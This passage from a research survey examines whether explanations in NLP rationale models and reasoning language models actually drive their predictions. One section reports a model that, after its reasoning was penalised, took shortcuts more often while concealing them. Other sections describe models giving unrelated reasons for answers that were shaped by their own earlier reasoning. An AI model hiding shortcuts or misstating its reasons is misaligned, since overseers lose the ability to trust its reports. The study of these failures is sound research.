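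On film reviews, adding the label head raised the share of the human rationale that the selector found from 11% to 28%, while precision fell from 68% to 61%. The label head probably helps there because annotators skip praise in a negative review, so a selector needs information about the verdict to match their choices. In MultiRC, the same sentences count as the rationale for right and wrong answers, so the label doesn't help to find them. Overlap with the human rationale rose only from 0.609 to 0.640.

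This account fits FEVER less well. Without the label head, overlap was only slightly lower (0.801 against 0.837), but label F1 fell by a tenth. BERT-to-BERT had similar overlap (0.812) and a much better label F1 (0.877), so the missing words can't explain the whole drop. Removing the label head also removes the filter, which depends on the label head's predictions, so the comparison changes two things at once.

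The same rows cast doubt on another explanation in the paper. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of ExPred's success to training the final predictor on the selector's own choices, which avoids BERT-to-BERT's mismatch between training and testing. ExPred without the label head is trained this way too, but it did better than BERT-to-BERT only on MultiRC (0.725 against 0.633). It did worse on film reviews (0.814 against 0.860) and FEVER (0.795 against 0.877). The networks differ in other details, but avoiding the mismatch isn't enough by itself to beat BERT-to-BERT on all three datasets.

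Zhang and colleagues chose the remaining setting, λ, to give the best combination of label F1 and overlap on validation data: 5 for film reviews, 2 for FEVER and 20 for MultiRC. Results were fairly stable between 1 and 50. Above 50, where the labels have little weight, label performance fell quickly, and they conclude that optimizing only for the rationale harms the prediction. But in the final MultiRC results, leaving the labels out of the first stage, the extreme case of a large λ, produced the best label F1 of any model that finds its own rationales. They don't specify whether the λ experiment measured the label head or the final predictor. If it measured the label head, we would expect a decline.

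### What ExPred repairs

Because ExPred is a pipeline, its selector and final predictor cannot interlock or end up sharing a code. Using full stops as blanks also rules out one of the codes described earlier, in which a selected full stop stands for a positive label, because a selected full stop looks the same as a blank.

As in FRESH, the final predictor can still learn any pattern in the selections. It receives the selected words in their original positions, so its input includes how many words were selected and where they were in the text. The selections can easily contain a pattern that depends on the label, because the selector's word scores come from a BERT network that has learned to predict the label from the full text.

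The filter may make the final predictor more likely to learn such a pattern. Suppose the label head classifies 950 of 1,000 training reviews correctly, and the selector tends to pick more words when the label head's answer is "negative". The filter removes the 50 misclassified reviews, so the label head's answer is correct for every review that remains. The final predictor can then do well in training by inferring that answer from the number of selected words and copying it. On new reviews the label head makes more mistakes, and the final predictor would copy those too.

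ExPred also closely fits the description of a dominant selector. For the film review that mentions Iran, the label head might predict "negative" because of the country, while the rationale head has learned from human annotations to select "disappointed".

ExPred's label head gives a first answer that a developer can inspect, whereas an ordinary selector's decision is hidden in its choice of words. The developer could compare this answer with the final prediction and treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement would prove little, since the final prediction might be copied from the first answer. ExPred itself doesn't make this comparison because it discards the label head's answer.

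Zhang and colleagues did not test for leakage, which they could have done by training a classifier on the masks alone, as Jacovi and Goldberg did for FRESH. They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency in a "soft" version of ExPred, which ranks words by the rationale head's scores. On FEVER and MultiRC, this version did better on both measures than attention and gradient scores from other networks. On film reviews, its comprehensiveness was better than that of attention (0.385 against 0.129), but its sufficiency was worse (0.163 against 0.097, where lower is better). These scores can't reveal a code, because deleting the selected words also deletes the code.

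### UNIREX: training the classifier to need the rationale

Later work kept the human rationales but mostly gave up the restriction on the predictor. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, train a classifier that predicts from the full text, together with an extractor that scores the importance of each word. Instead of hiding the other words, they add the two faithfulness scores to the loss:

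L = label loss + α_c · comprehensiveness loss + α_s · sufficiency loss + α_p · rationale loss.

The rationale loss compares the extractor's scores with the human rationale, much as in ExPred. The comprehensiveness loss is

max(−m, loss on the full text − loss without the rationale) + m.

Suppose the margin m is 1 and the classifier's loss is 0.1 on the full text and 0.3 without the rationale. The comprehensiveness loss is then 0.1 − 0.3 + 1 = 0.8. If training raises the loss without the rationale to 0.9, the comprehensiveness loss falls to 0.2. The classifier thus learns to do badly when the rationale is missing. The sufficiency loss similarly rewards the classifier for doing well on the rationale alone.

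Choosing the top-scoring words is an all-or-nothing step, so gradients from these two losses can't pass through it. When the classifier and the extractor are separate networks, the extractor learns only from human rationales, and the faithfulness losses change only the classifier. UNIREX therefore trains the classifier to depend on words that people would choose, rather than looking for the words that an existing classifier uses. In a second version, the classifier and the extractor share an encoder, as ExPred's heads do.

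Chan and colleagues tested several combinations of these losses. They also built FRESH+P, in which a predictor receives only the words chosen by an extractor trained on human rationales. Overlap and label F1 are out of 100. The overlap scores aren't comparable with ExPred's, because the networks and the length of text they accept differ.

| Training | Movie Reviews, overlap | Movie Reviews, comprehensiveness | Movie Reviews, label | MultiRC, overlap | MultiRC, comprehensiveness | MultiRC, label |
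|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationales only | 89.5 | 0.024 | 95.8 | 77.9 | 0.127 | 69.9 |
| Human rationales and faithfulness losses, separate networks | 88.7 | 0.283 | 94.3 | 77.6 | 0.135 | 67.5 |
| Human rationales and faithfulness losses, shared encoder | 86.2 | 0.313 | 94.8 | 77.8 | 0.198 | 69.2 |
| Faithfulness losses only, words scored by gradients | 36.3 | 0.505 | 93.3 | 43.7 | 0.505 | 66.2 |
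| FRESH+P | 89.5 | 0.193 | 74.8 | 77.9 | 0.000 | 38.4 |

The first row shows how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. On film reviews, the extractor matched the human rationales very closely, yet removing the words it extracted lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.024, so the classifier evidently relied on other parts of the review. Adding the faithfulness losses increased this drop to about 0.3 while only slightly reducing accuracy, but the drop reached 0.505 for models that did not use human rationales.

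FRESH+P's low scores are weak evidence against restricting the predictor. On MultiRC, its overlap is as good as that of the UNIREX models, but its label F1 is 38.4. On CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with five possible answers, its accuracy was 20.4%, which is what guessing would give. A likely reason is that people mark the passage or the question but not the candidate answer, so an extractor that imitates them removes the answer the predictor has to judge. ExPred's 0.698 on MultiRC suggests that a restricted predictor can work there. The composite scores on which UNIREX beats its strongest rival by more than 30% include these collapsed baselines, so they probably overstate its advantage.

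Zhang and colleagues had left the cost of human rationales as an open question, and a result from UNIREX bears on it. On short film-review sentences, UNIREX still ranked words well when only 0.5% of the training examples, about 35 sentences, came with human rationales. Its ranking score was around 0.75, compared with 0.86 when every example had one.

Chan and colleagues also asked five people to guess the models' predictions for 50 sentences from the highlighted words in each. A version of A2R trained on human rationales had some of the best overlap scores, but people guessed its predictions least accurately, at 41%, because its labels often didn't match its highlights. For the sentence "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", it selected much the same words as people did but predicted "positive".

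### REFER: feedback through the selection

*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) keeps UNIREX's losses but also uses them to train the extractor. To estimate a gradient through the selection of top-scoring words, it makes the selection twice, first with the current scores and then with scores shifted in the direction that should lower the loss. If "smoking" enters the second selection and "green" drops out, training raises the score of "smoking" and lowers that of "green". This restores the feedback that pipelines had removed, so the extractor can learn which words the classifier needs as well as which words people mark.

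On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, REFER's composite score was 0.957, compared with 0.838 for the best version of UNIREX. Most of the improvement came from sufficiency, which fell from 0.356 to 0.040. Comprehensiveness was slightly worse (0.309 against 0.353). The abstract also claims a 3% improvement on CoS-E, but UNIREX scored slightly higher in the detailed results (0.813 against 0.808).

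The human rationales did not make REFER more accurate on unfamiliar data either. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini trained it on e-SNLI with and without the additional losses and tested both versions on five other sets of sentence pairs. With the losses, accuracy was 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points lower on four of them. On the fifth it rose from 76% to 78%, but that set has only 50 examples, so the model got just one more answer right.

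### Whether the classifier follows the human rationales

A model can learn to highlight the right words without relying on them more for its prediction. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this for classifiers that have no separate rationale head. They trained the classifiers with an additional loss that compares importance scores, such as the attention in the top layer, with human rationales. They then measured importance with methods that the loss had not targeted.

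On short film-review sentences, training raised the agreement between top-layer attention and human rationales from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100. For two methods that trace the influence of words through every layer, agreement went from 59.0 to 64.5 and from 58.5 to 58.4. Training changed top-layer attention but hardly affected which words mattered in the network as a whole.

Ferreira and colleagues produced a real change by targeting a score that covers all the layers and requiring a close match. Agreement then rose to 87.9 and 76.9 under the same two methods, but classification got worse, by about two points on the original task and a similar amount on Yelp and Amazon reviews. The milder training had slightly improved accuracy on unfamiliar reviews, mainly because fewer of the 15 runs turned out badly. Greater dependence on human rationales can't explain that improvement, because the milder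 training hadn't increased the classifier's dependence on them.

This study did not include ExPred, but its finding raises the question of whether the label head and the rationale head in ExPred's first stage rely on the same words. The two heads share an encoder, but nothing in the loss makes them do so. The final predictor is less likely to rely on words that annotators would leave out, because it receives them only if the selector picks them.

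Human rationales don't reliably improve accuracy either. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four language models on six datasets, with an additional loss that steered attention toward human rationales. The effect varied with the task and the model, and BERT improved at recognizing arguments on topics outside its training data. They also trained models to pick out the rationale words, as ExPred's rationale head does, and found that success at this was unrelated to how well the rationales alone supported the label. This fits the ExPred results, where higher overlap with human rationales did not always mean better labels.

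### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Recent models still use human rationales to guide attention rather than restrict the input. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) train a hate speech classifier with an added loss that penalizes differences between its attention and human rationales. On English and Portuguese data, they report explanations 2.4 times as good as those of existing models. The classifier still processes every word, so Ferreira and colleagues' doubts about attention apply directly to it.

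*Less Is Moral* (2026) describes a model that detects moral themes in text and resembles ExPred's first stage more closely. Its selector first learns from human rationales, with a penalty on abrupt changes between neighboring words that favors whole phrases. The model then mixes the selector's weights with ordinary attention:

weight = (1 − α) · attention + α · rationale weight.

With α at 0.5, a word with an attention of 0.20 and a rationale weight of 0 still has a final weight of 0.10. The selector influences the prediction without excluding any words, which is meant to preserve context.

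REKD, the 2026 model by Dai and Goebel, keeps the restricted predictor but replaces the human annotators with a larger model. If the larger model selects words for the wrong reasons, the smaller one can learn to select them too.

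## When the rationale is written and the predictor can still see the input

The rationales described so far consist of words from the input. On some tasks, no selection of words explains the label, because the reason includes a fact that the input leaves out. In one contradictory sentence pair from e-SNLI, the dataset used to test REFER, the first sentence mentions an adult holding a stick and the second an adult walking away empty-handed. A selector could pick "holds a stick" and "empty-handed", but only a written rationale can add that holding a stick takes a hand.

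When the first stage writes an explanation e about the input x, designers can build the second stage in two ways:

label = predictor(e) or label = predictor(x, e).

In the first design, the predictor still receives only the explanation, but the explanation can now contain anything, including claims that aren't in the input or the label itself. In the second design, the predictor can make up for whatever the explanation omits, but it can also ignore the explanation.

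### Explaining before predicting on e-SNLI

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected explanations by showing annotators each sentence pair with its correct label, which was entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. The annotators highlighted the essential words and then wrote an explanation using them.

Camburu and colleagues trained two kinds of model on this data. One predicts a label from the pair and then writes an explanation for that label. The other uses two separately trained networks, one that writes an explanation without receiving a label and one that predicts the label from the explanation alone. The last column of the table comes from a hand check of 100 test pairs.

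| Model | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 84.0% | – |
| Predict, then explain | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Models that explained first were more than two points less accurate than models that predicted first, but their explanations were better. The order may not be the only cause, because Camburu and colleagues tuned the predict-first models for label accuracy and the explain-first models for explanation quality.

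The e-SNLI paper argues that when the explain-first model predicts the right label, it is more likely to do so for the right reasons. But the model's labels were right about 82% of the time and its explanations at most 64% of the time, so the second network must often have predicted the right label from a faulty explanation.

When the second network received human explanations, it predicted the label with 96.8% accuracy, and the phrasing of those explanations may have helped. They tend to use "implies" for entailment and "does not imply" for neutral pairs. Camburu and colleagues had annotators rewrite the 11% of explanations that followed a stock template too closely, but milder patterns remain. A network could learn that "does not imply" means "neutral" regardless of what the explanation compares, which would be a written form of degeneration.

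### Explanations that need the question

Camburu and colleagues had asked for explanations that make sense by themselves, but people don't usually write that way. In CoS-E, the set of commonsense questions, one question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the human explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. A predictor that receives only the explanation and the choices has to infer the question.

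Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) measured how much this matters in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. They used T5, a pre-trained network that turns one text into another. They trained every predictor that receives explanations on human-written ones. The first and last rows of the table follow from the accuracy differences they report.

| What the predictor receives | e-SNLI | CoS-E, 3 choices | CoS-E, 5 choices |
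|---|---|---|---|
| Input alone | 91.0% | 69.2% | 61.8% |
| Human explanation alone | 97.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% |
| Human explanation and input | 98.7% | 90.4% | 80.8% |
| Model's explanation alone | 89.1% | 53.5% | 45.5% |
| Model's explanation and input | 89.3% | 57.1% | 49.0% |

Adding the input to a human explanation raised accuracy by only one point on e-SNLI but by 12 points on CoS-E with five choices, so even explanations written by people were often insufficient on their own.

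The full explain-then-predict model, in the fourth row, did much worse on CoS-E than a model that answered the question directly. Also giving the predictor the question barely helped. It could have reached 61.8% by ignoring the explanations, but it had learned to rely on them from good human ones, so bad ones led to wrong answers. A predictor that can see the input is no longer guaranteed to base its prediction on the explanation, but in this case the prediction still depended heavily on it.

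Wiegreffe and colleagues also trained a single T5 model to produce both the label and the explanation. On the five-choice questions, the explanation-only predictor chose the right answer 53.2% of the time when given this model's explanations and 45.5% of the time when given explanations written without a label. They argue that an explanation must explain a particular answer, so a first stage that receives no label must implicitly choose one before it writes. Such a first stage resembles a dominant selector.

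### LIREx: an explanation the classifier hardly needs

Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020), in *LIREx*, gave the predictor both the input and the explanation in order to improve accuracy. Their model handles a sentence pair in four steps:

1. For each of the three possible labels, a network marks the words in the second sentence that bear on that label.
2. GPT-2, an early language model, writes an explanation from each of the three marked versions.
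3. An ordinary classifier predicts a label from the pair, and LIREx keeps the explanation that belongs to this label.
4. A final classifier receives the pair and the chosen explanation and predicts the label again.

Accuracy on the e-SNLI sentence pairs rose from 91.55% without explanations to 91.87% with them. Zhao and Vydiswaran then removed parts of the final classifier's input at test time. Accuracy was 91.07% without the explanation and 62.21% with the explanation alone. They conclude that the model depends on both the sentence pair and the explanation, and that the explanations "do demonstrate faithfulness", though they find it unclear why removing the explanation matters so little.

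A drop of 0.8 points suggests that the final classifier depended very little on the explanation. Replacing the chosen explanation with one picked at random from the three lowered accuracy by only 0.25 points. A classifier that Zhao and Vydiswaran trained on the chosen explanations alone reached 90.03%, so the explanations were informative. Most of that information probably came from the third step, where a classifier with access to the full pair had already picked the explanation to match its own prediction. The final classifier also had the pair, so it could reach the same label without the explanation.

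The same swap had a much larger effect with explanations from NILE, an earlier model that writes a separate explanation for each label. Accuracy fell from 91.46% to 85.58%. Zhao and Vydiswaran attribute the fall to NILE's spurious explanations. But an explanation written to support "contradiction" also tends to reveal that label, so the final classifier may have been recovering the earlier prediction from the explanations. If so, its answer depended on the explanation but not on the reasons in it.

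### Detecting explanations that restate the label

An explanation such as "The answer is True" is sufficient for any predictor and explains nothing. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, designed a score that gives no credit for this kind of leakage. They tested it on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The procedure has three stages:

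1. **Find the leaking words.** A very simple model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. A gradient-based method then measures how much each word contributes to its predictions across the dataset, and words above a threshold count as leaks. The model is simple on purpose, because it can learn what "True" signals but can't follow an argument.
2. **Break their link with the label.** A T5 model blanks out the leaking words and fills the gaps twice, once to suit the answer "true" and once to suit "false". The correct label stays the same, so "The answer is False" now also appears with questions whose answer is true.
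3. **Train an evaluator on all versions.** It predicts the label from the question and the explanation, with a penalty that favors predictors that work equally well on every version. A predictor that relies on the leaking words fails on some of them.

The score compares this evaluator with a second model that receives only the question:

score = average of [log p(correct label | question, explanation) − log p(correct label | question)].

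For example, an explanation that raises the probability of the correct label from 0.50 to 0.56 scores log(0.56 / 0.50) ≈ 0.11. The table compares RORA with the same score computed without the three stages.

| Explanation | RORA | Without leakage control |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| Relevant facts, plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 |
| Question and answer reworded as a statement | 0.043 | 0.505 |
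| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.673 |

On a true-or-false question that would otherwise be a coin flip, the highest possible score is log 2 ≈ 0.693. Without leakage control, an explanation that states the answer scores close to this maximum, whether or not it also includes the facts. RORA gives almost the same score to the facts with and without the answer, and a low score to the two explanations that only restate the answer.

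RORA also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as crowdworkers, although its correlation with their ratings of individual explanations was modest (0.36). Jiang and colleagues point out that RORA doesn't check whether an explanation is factually correct. It also can't show whether the model that wrote the explanation used it, because RORA trains its own evaluator. A model could choose its answer by a shortcut and then write an explanation full of relevant facts, and that explanation would score well.

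### Why a matching explanation may not be a cause

*READER* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to detect AI-generated text. The model writes a few sentences of reasons and then gives its verdict, "human" or "AI". It learned this format from about 20,000 explanations by GPT-5, all of which ended in the correct verdict, and was then trained further on texts that had labels but no explanations.

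To check whether READER's explanations match its verdicts, Su and colleagues removed the words "AI" and "human" from the explanations and trained a separate classifier to predict the verdict from what remained. The classifier recovered READER's verdict 99.8% of the time, and 97.8% of the time when that verdict was wrong. They conclude that the explanations are "not merely decorative output fields".

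The result shows that the explanation and verdict agree, which could happen in two ways. READER might derive the verdict from the reasons, or it might reach a verdict while processing the text and then generate reasons that match it, such as "polished yet generic" for a text it is about to label AI-generated. The classifier would do equally well in both cases. Su and colleagues stress that the test measures only how predictive the explanations are and how well they match the verdict.

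Another result suggests that READER doesn't need the explanation much. Its accuracy was 95.3% when it gave reasons and 94.3% when it gave only a verdict. The explanations can also cite evidence that isn't in the input, which an extracted rationale cannot do. In one example, READER correctly classifies a short review of cat food as AI-generated and gives as one reason that the review is "praising taste while emphasizing convenience", but the review mentions neither.

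Testing whether the prediction depends on the explanation would require changing the explanation while keeping the text the same. For example, READER could be given the same cat food review with reasons for calling it human-written, to see whether its prediction changes.

### The order of reasons and answers in language models

Language models that reason before answering follow the second design, predictor(x, e). They generate text one token at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it, so the answer can draw on both the question and the reasoning. If the answer comes first, as it deliberately does in predict-select-verify, it cannot depend on the explanation, which doesn't exist yet.

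*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) compares the two orders in GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models were asked to label 300 items from each of five datasets and to quote the parts of the document that support each label. The table gives label accuracy.

| Task | GPT-4, label first | GPT-4, evidence first | Gemini, label first | Gemini, evidence first |
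|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 89.7% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 87.4% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 87.0% | 83.3% | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks in comments) | 79.0% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 69.0% |
| Evidence Inference | 87.0% | 88.8% | 83.9% | 83.1% |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 83.5% | 78.3% | 80.9% | 81.9% |

Elbakian and Carton found that GPT-4 was significantly more accurate with the label first on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC, by 3.6 to 5.2 points. The order made no significant difference for Gemini. Their introduction nonetheless summarizes the results as no effect of order.

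Neither result shows whether the answer depends on the quotations. We would expect similar accuracy if the model takes its answer from the document in both cases. GPT-4's lower accuracy when it wrote the evidence first suggests that writing the quotations affected the answer, but perhaps only by making the task more complicated.

On SciFact, GPT-4's wrong labels tended to come with poor evidence. Its quotations had an average F1 of 0.76 against the human evidence when its label was right and 0.11 when its label was wrong. Poor evidence can therefore warn someone checking the model's work that the answer may be wrong. But like the READER result, this shows agreement between evidence and label, which could have a common cause, such as a document that the model misunderstood.

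Asking a language model which words mattered may also be less reliable than measuring their influence. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared the words that language models named with those that attention and gradients identified, masking the words to check whether the prediction changed. They report that the words the models named were less faithful.

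### Changing the reasoning and watching the answer

Several experiments from 2026 change a model's written reasoning and keep the question fixed. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, used 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." Without interference, the models included one expected item, Einstein in this example, more than 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the reasoning that called for leaving that item out and gave a reason. Some reasons were plausible, such as pseudoscientific groups misusing Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans.

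| Model | Expected item included, plausible reason | Expected item included, extreme reason | Admitted the plausible reason | Admitted the extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The written reasoning clearly influenced the answers. The last two columns show how often the models gave the inserted reason when the researchers asked why the item was missing. They usually gave an unrelated reason, such as having aimed for a variety of fields. The explanation a model gives after answering can therefore omit a cause in its own earlier reasoning.

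These requests make influence easy to produce, since a list of great scientists has no single correct answer and the inserted sentence amounts to an instruction. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used questions with correct answers. They took reasoning that had led a model to the right answer, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. In a math problem, they might change a 2 to a 7. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, then gave a wrong answer. Jia and Mu count any wrong answer as following the error.

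| Task | Accuracy without interference | Answers that followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the task was for the model, the more its answer depended on the corrupted step. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A version of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed errors less often overall, and how often it did so varied less between tasks.

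The tasks also differed in the kind of error that Jia and Mu inserted, so they ran further tests to separate the effect of error type from that of difficulty. Changed numbers misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on school math but in 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty accounts for almost all the variation. But misleading statements succeeded at most 24.2% of the time on the same arithmetic, so the kind of error can also matter a great deal.

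The figure of 40.9% may also be too high. Human annotators reviewed one group of BIG-Bench Hard answers that had counted as following the error, and judged that in 40% of them the model had ignored the error and gone wrong for another reason. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by using edits that imply a specific new answer and counting only switches to that answer. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) adds a placebo edit, which keeps the meaning the same and so should not change the answer. The paper also includes questions that the model originally got wrong. Jia and Mu left those out, which may make models look less dependent on their reasoning than they are, because a model is more likely to have another way to reach an answer it got right.

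The low figure on school math shows that Gemma's answer seldom depended on the one altered step. It doesn't show that the model could do without written reasoning, because Gemma still had the steps before the corrupted one and could write new ones after it.

### When the model has another route to the answer

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks where the explanation determines the answer by a fixed rule. To grade a chemistry answer, for example, a model fills in a checklist of true-or-false items with points attached, then gives the total. If the researchers change an item from true to false, only one new total is correct.

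One study tested 12 open models on grading, fact-checking, checking statements against tables and predicting the output of short programs. It measured how often a model's answer matched its own explanation, and how often the two matched both before and after an edit. The second rate was lower by an average of roughly 20 percentage points on three of the tasks and by about 7 on the table task.

The most striking result came from Qwen3-235B, the largest model, on the programs. Its answer matched its own step-by-step trace 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited trace only 16% of the time. The model could still see the program, so it could work out the real output and ignore the trace. Smaller models, which are worse at simulating code, often followed the edited trace more closely.

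Somov and colleagues then had the model pass its checklist to a small program that computed the total, so the model no longer added up the points itself. In most cases, the difference between the two figures shrank to less than three points. They attribute much of the original problem to the difficulty of applying the rule. That is plausible for small models and long checklists, but it doesn't explain why the largest model did worst on the programs. There, they also conclude that strong models were bypassing the trace.

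The tool restores the first design, predictor(e). It receives the checklist but not the student's answer, so the total can depend only on the checklist. As with an extracted rationale, this guarantee covers just the last step, because the model may have filled in the checklist to fit a grade it had already chosen.

Telling the model to rely on the explanation worked less well. When Somov and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B to treat the checklist as the most reliable source, the share of answers that matched the checklist both before and after an edit rose from 52% to 63% on grading but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. Training the model to prefer answers that follow the edited explanation raised the grading figure to 73%. On fact-checking, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92%, but the model followed edits no more often than before (29%). *LIFT* (2025) pursues the same aim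 by replacing a reasoning step with a counterfactual statement, measuring how far the probability of the original answer falls, and fine-tuning the model to make that fall larger.

### Reasoning that stays off the page

Editing a written step can show that the answer depends on it, but not that the written steps include everything the answer depends on. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a case in which the written steps left something out. During one training run, the company accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning a penalty for taking shortcuts. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

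A model can leave out a step in this way only if it can do the step without writing it down. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. The editing experiments mostly used small or older open models, because editing a model's reasoning requires full access to it. Stronger models can probably do more steps without writing them down, so their answers may depend less on what they write than these experiments suggest, at least on tasks that were difficult for the models tested.

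## What tests can show about whether a prediction uses its rationale

Researchers can test an extracted rationale in more ways than one the model writes itself. They can delete it, edit it, change the words around it or give it to a different predictor, and check what happens to the label. No single test shows whether the prediction uses its rationale, because each checks something narrower and a bad model can pass it.

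| Test | Question it answers | A bad model that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Does the rationale alone lead to the same label? | One that selects the first word for one class and the last word for the other |
| Comprehensiveness | Does the prediction suffer without the rationale? | The same model, because its predictor can only guess once the coded word is gone |
| Overlap with human rationales | Would people have picked these words? | A dominant selector that rejects a film because of "Iran" and then picks "disappointed", as annotators would |
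| Mask-only probe | Do the selected positions reveal the label? | One that uses commas and full stops as a code |
| Complement accuracy | Did the selector leave evidence behind? | One that selects all the evidence plus a coded word, and uses only the coded word |
| Independent predictor | Do the words support the label by themselves? | A selector that decides first and then picks words typical of that label |
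| Synonym edits | Does the selection stay the same when the meaning does? | One that always selects the first ten words |
| Misleading text | Does the selector leave irrelevant text out? | One that hardly uses the text, so an added sentence has little effect |
| Other kinds of text | Does the model still work elsewhere? | One with a code, if its selector classifies the new texts well |

### What sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure

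If the predictor receives only the rationale, its confidence on the full text is defined as its confidence on the rationale. Sufficiency, the difference between the two, is therefore 0, the ideal score, whatever the selector picks. For example, when the first-word and last-word model selects "this", its predictor is 100% confident. If "this" is removed, the predictor receives only blanks and gives each class 50%. Comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence, is then 0.5, which also looks good.

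A classifier that uses the full text does not pass automatically, but Hsia and colleagues showed how to inflate its scores. They trained a second network to distinguish complete reviews, rationales alone and reviews without their rationales. A wrapper sent complete reviews to the original classifier, but set the confidence in the predicted label to 100% for a rationale alone and 0% for a review without its rationale. The predicted labels and rationales for complete film reviews stayed the same, but the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME reached without the wrapper. Such a wrapper would have to be built deliberately, but it shows how much the scores depend on a model's behavior on fragments, which the model may never encounter in use.

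Sufficiency also depends on the words outside the rationale. Suppose two reviews both contain the rationale "great acting", which by itself gives the correct label, "positive", a probability of 0.80. The full text gives 0.95 for the first review, where the rest is also favorable, and 0.70 for the second, where the rest is critical of the plot. Sufficiency is then 0.15 for the first and −0.10 for the second. The second score is better because it is lower, although the rationale supports the label equally well in both reviews.

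Kamp and colleagues therefore propose calling the score "contextual impact". They computed it for human rationales on six datasets with four language models. In most cases, predictions were more often correct where the score was high, although they had expected the reverse. On one task, the accuracy of a BERT classifier trained with human rationales was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of examples with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest. The gap on a comparable task was 75 points for GPT-Neo, but only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

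Part of this pattern follows from how the score is calculated. The score starts from the probability of the correct label on the full text, so it can be high only if that probability is high, which usually means that the prediction is right. The formula itself, as in the two reviews above, is a stronger reason for the new name than this pattern is.

### Giving the rationale to another predictor

Testing whether a rationale supports the prediction requires a predictor that has never trained on the selector's choices. Jethani and colleagues point out that a new predictor trained on the rationales can learn the same code as the original one, in which the selector's choice of words signals the label.

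In *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, Holvoet (2025) tested rationales with a BERT classifier trained on full texts. The task was FEVER, where the model has to judge a claim against a passage. Holvoet penalized the selector for choosing any word of the claim. The task is close to impossible without the claim, and a classifier trained on the passages alone was right only 56% of the time. Yet a jointly trained model that selected 10% of the text and nothing from the claim was right 80% of the time. Given the same rationales, the full-text classifier was right 49% of the time. One of these rationales, for a claim about the Indonesian province of Papua, consisted almost entirely of the words "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia" in various orders.

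Some models trained without the penalty did much the same. Models without it selected from 2% to 94% of the claim, depending on the random starting point, and several that selected only 2% to 4% still had a test accuracy of 75% to 77%. The full-text classifier had never trained on fragments, which could explain some of its poor performance. But its accuracy was 84% on the rationales of an ordinary model that selected most of the claim, so incomplete text alone did not make it fail.

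### The selector as a second unexplained model

Zheng and colleagues argue that no test of the rationale is enough, because the selector is itself a neural network that nobody has explained. They start from the code described earlier, in which the number of selected words reveals a full-text classifier's label, and make it harder to notice:

1. The selector passes on the three most positive words if the classifier's label is positive, and the three most negative words if it is negative. Every rationale now looks like a reason.
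2. A single network learns to imitate the classifier and the selector together. The result looks like any other explain-then-predict model, but its rationales explain no more than before.
3. Ordinary training could produce the same network without anyone intending it.

A penalty for omitting evidence would not solve this, because the selector could pass on all the evidence and add the code. Zheng and colleagues compare the rationale to the list of numbers that an image classifier computes just before its output. Similar images have similar numbers, but nobody treats them as an explanation, because the network that computed them is opaque. The comparison slightly understates how informative rationales are, since a reader can at least judge whether "ruby red-amber" supports a high rating for look.

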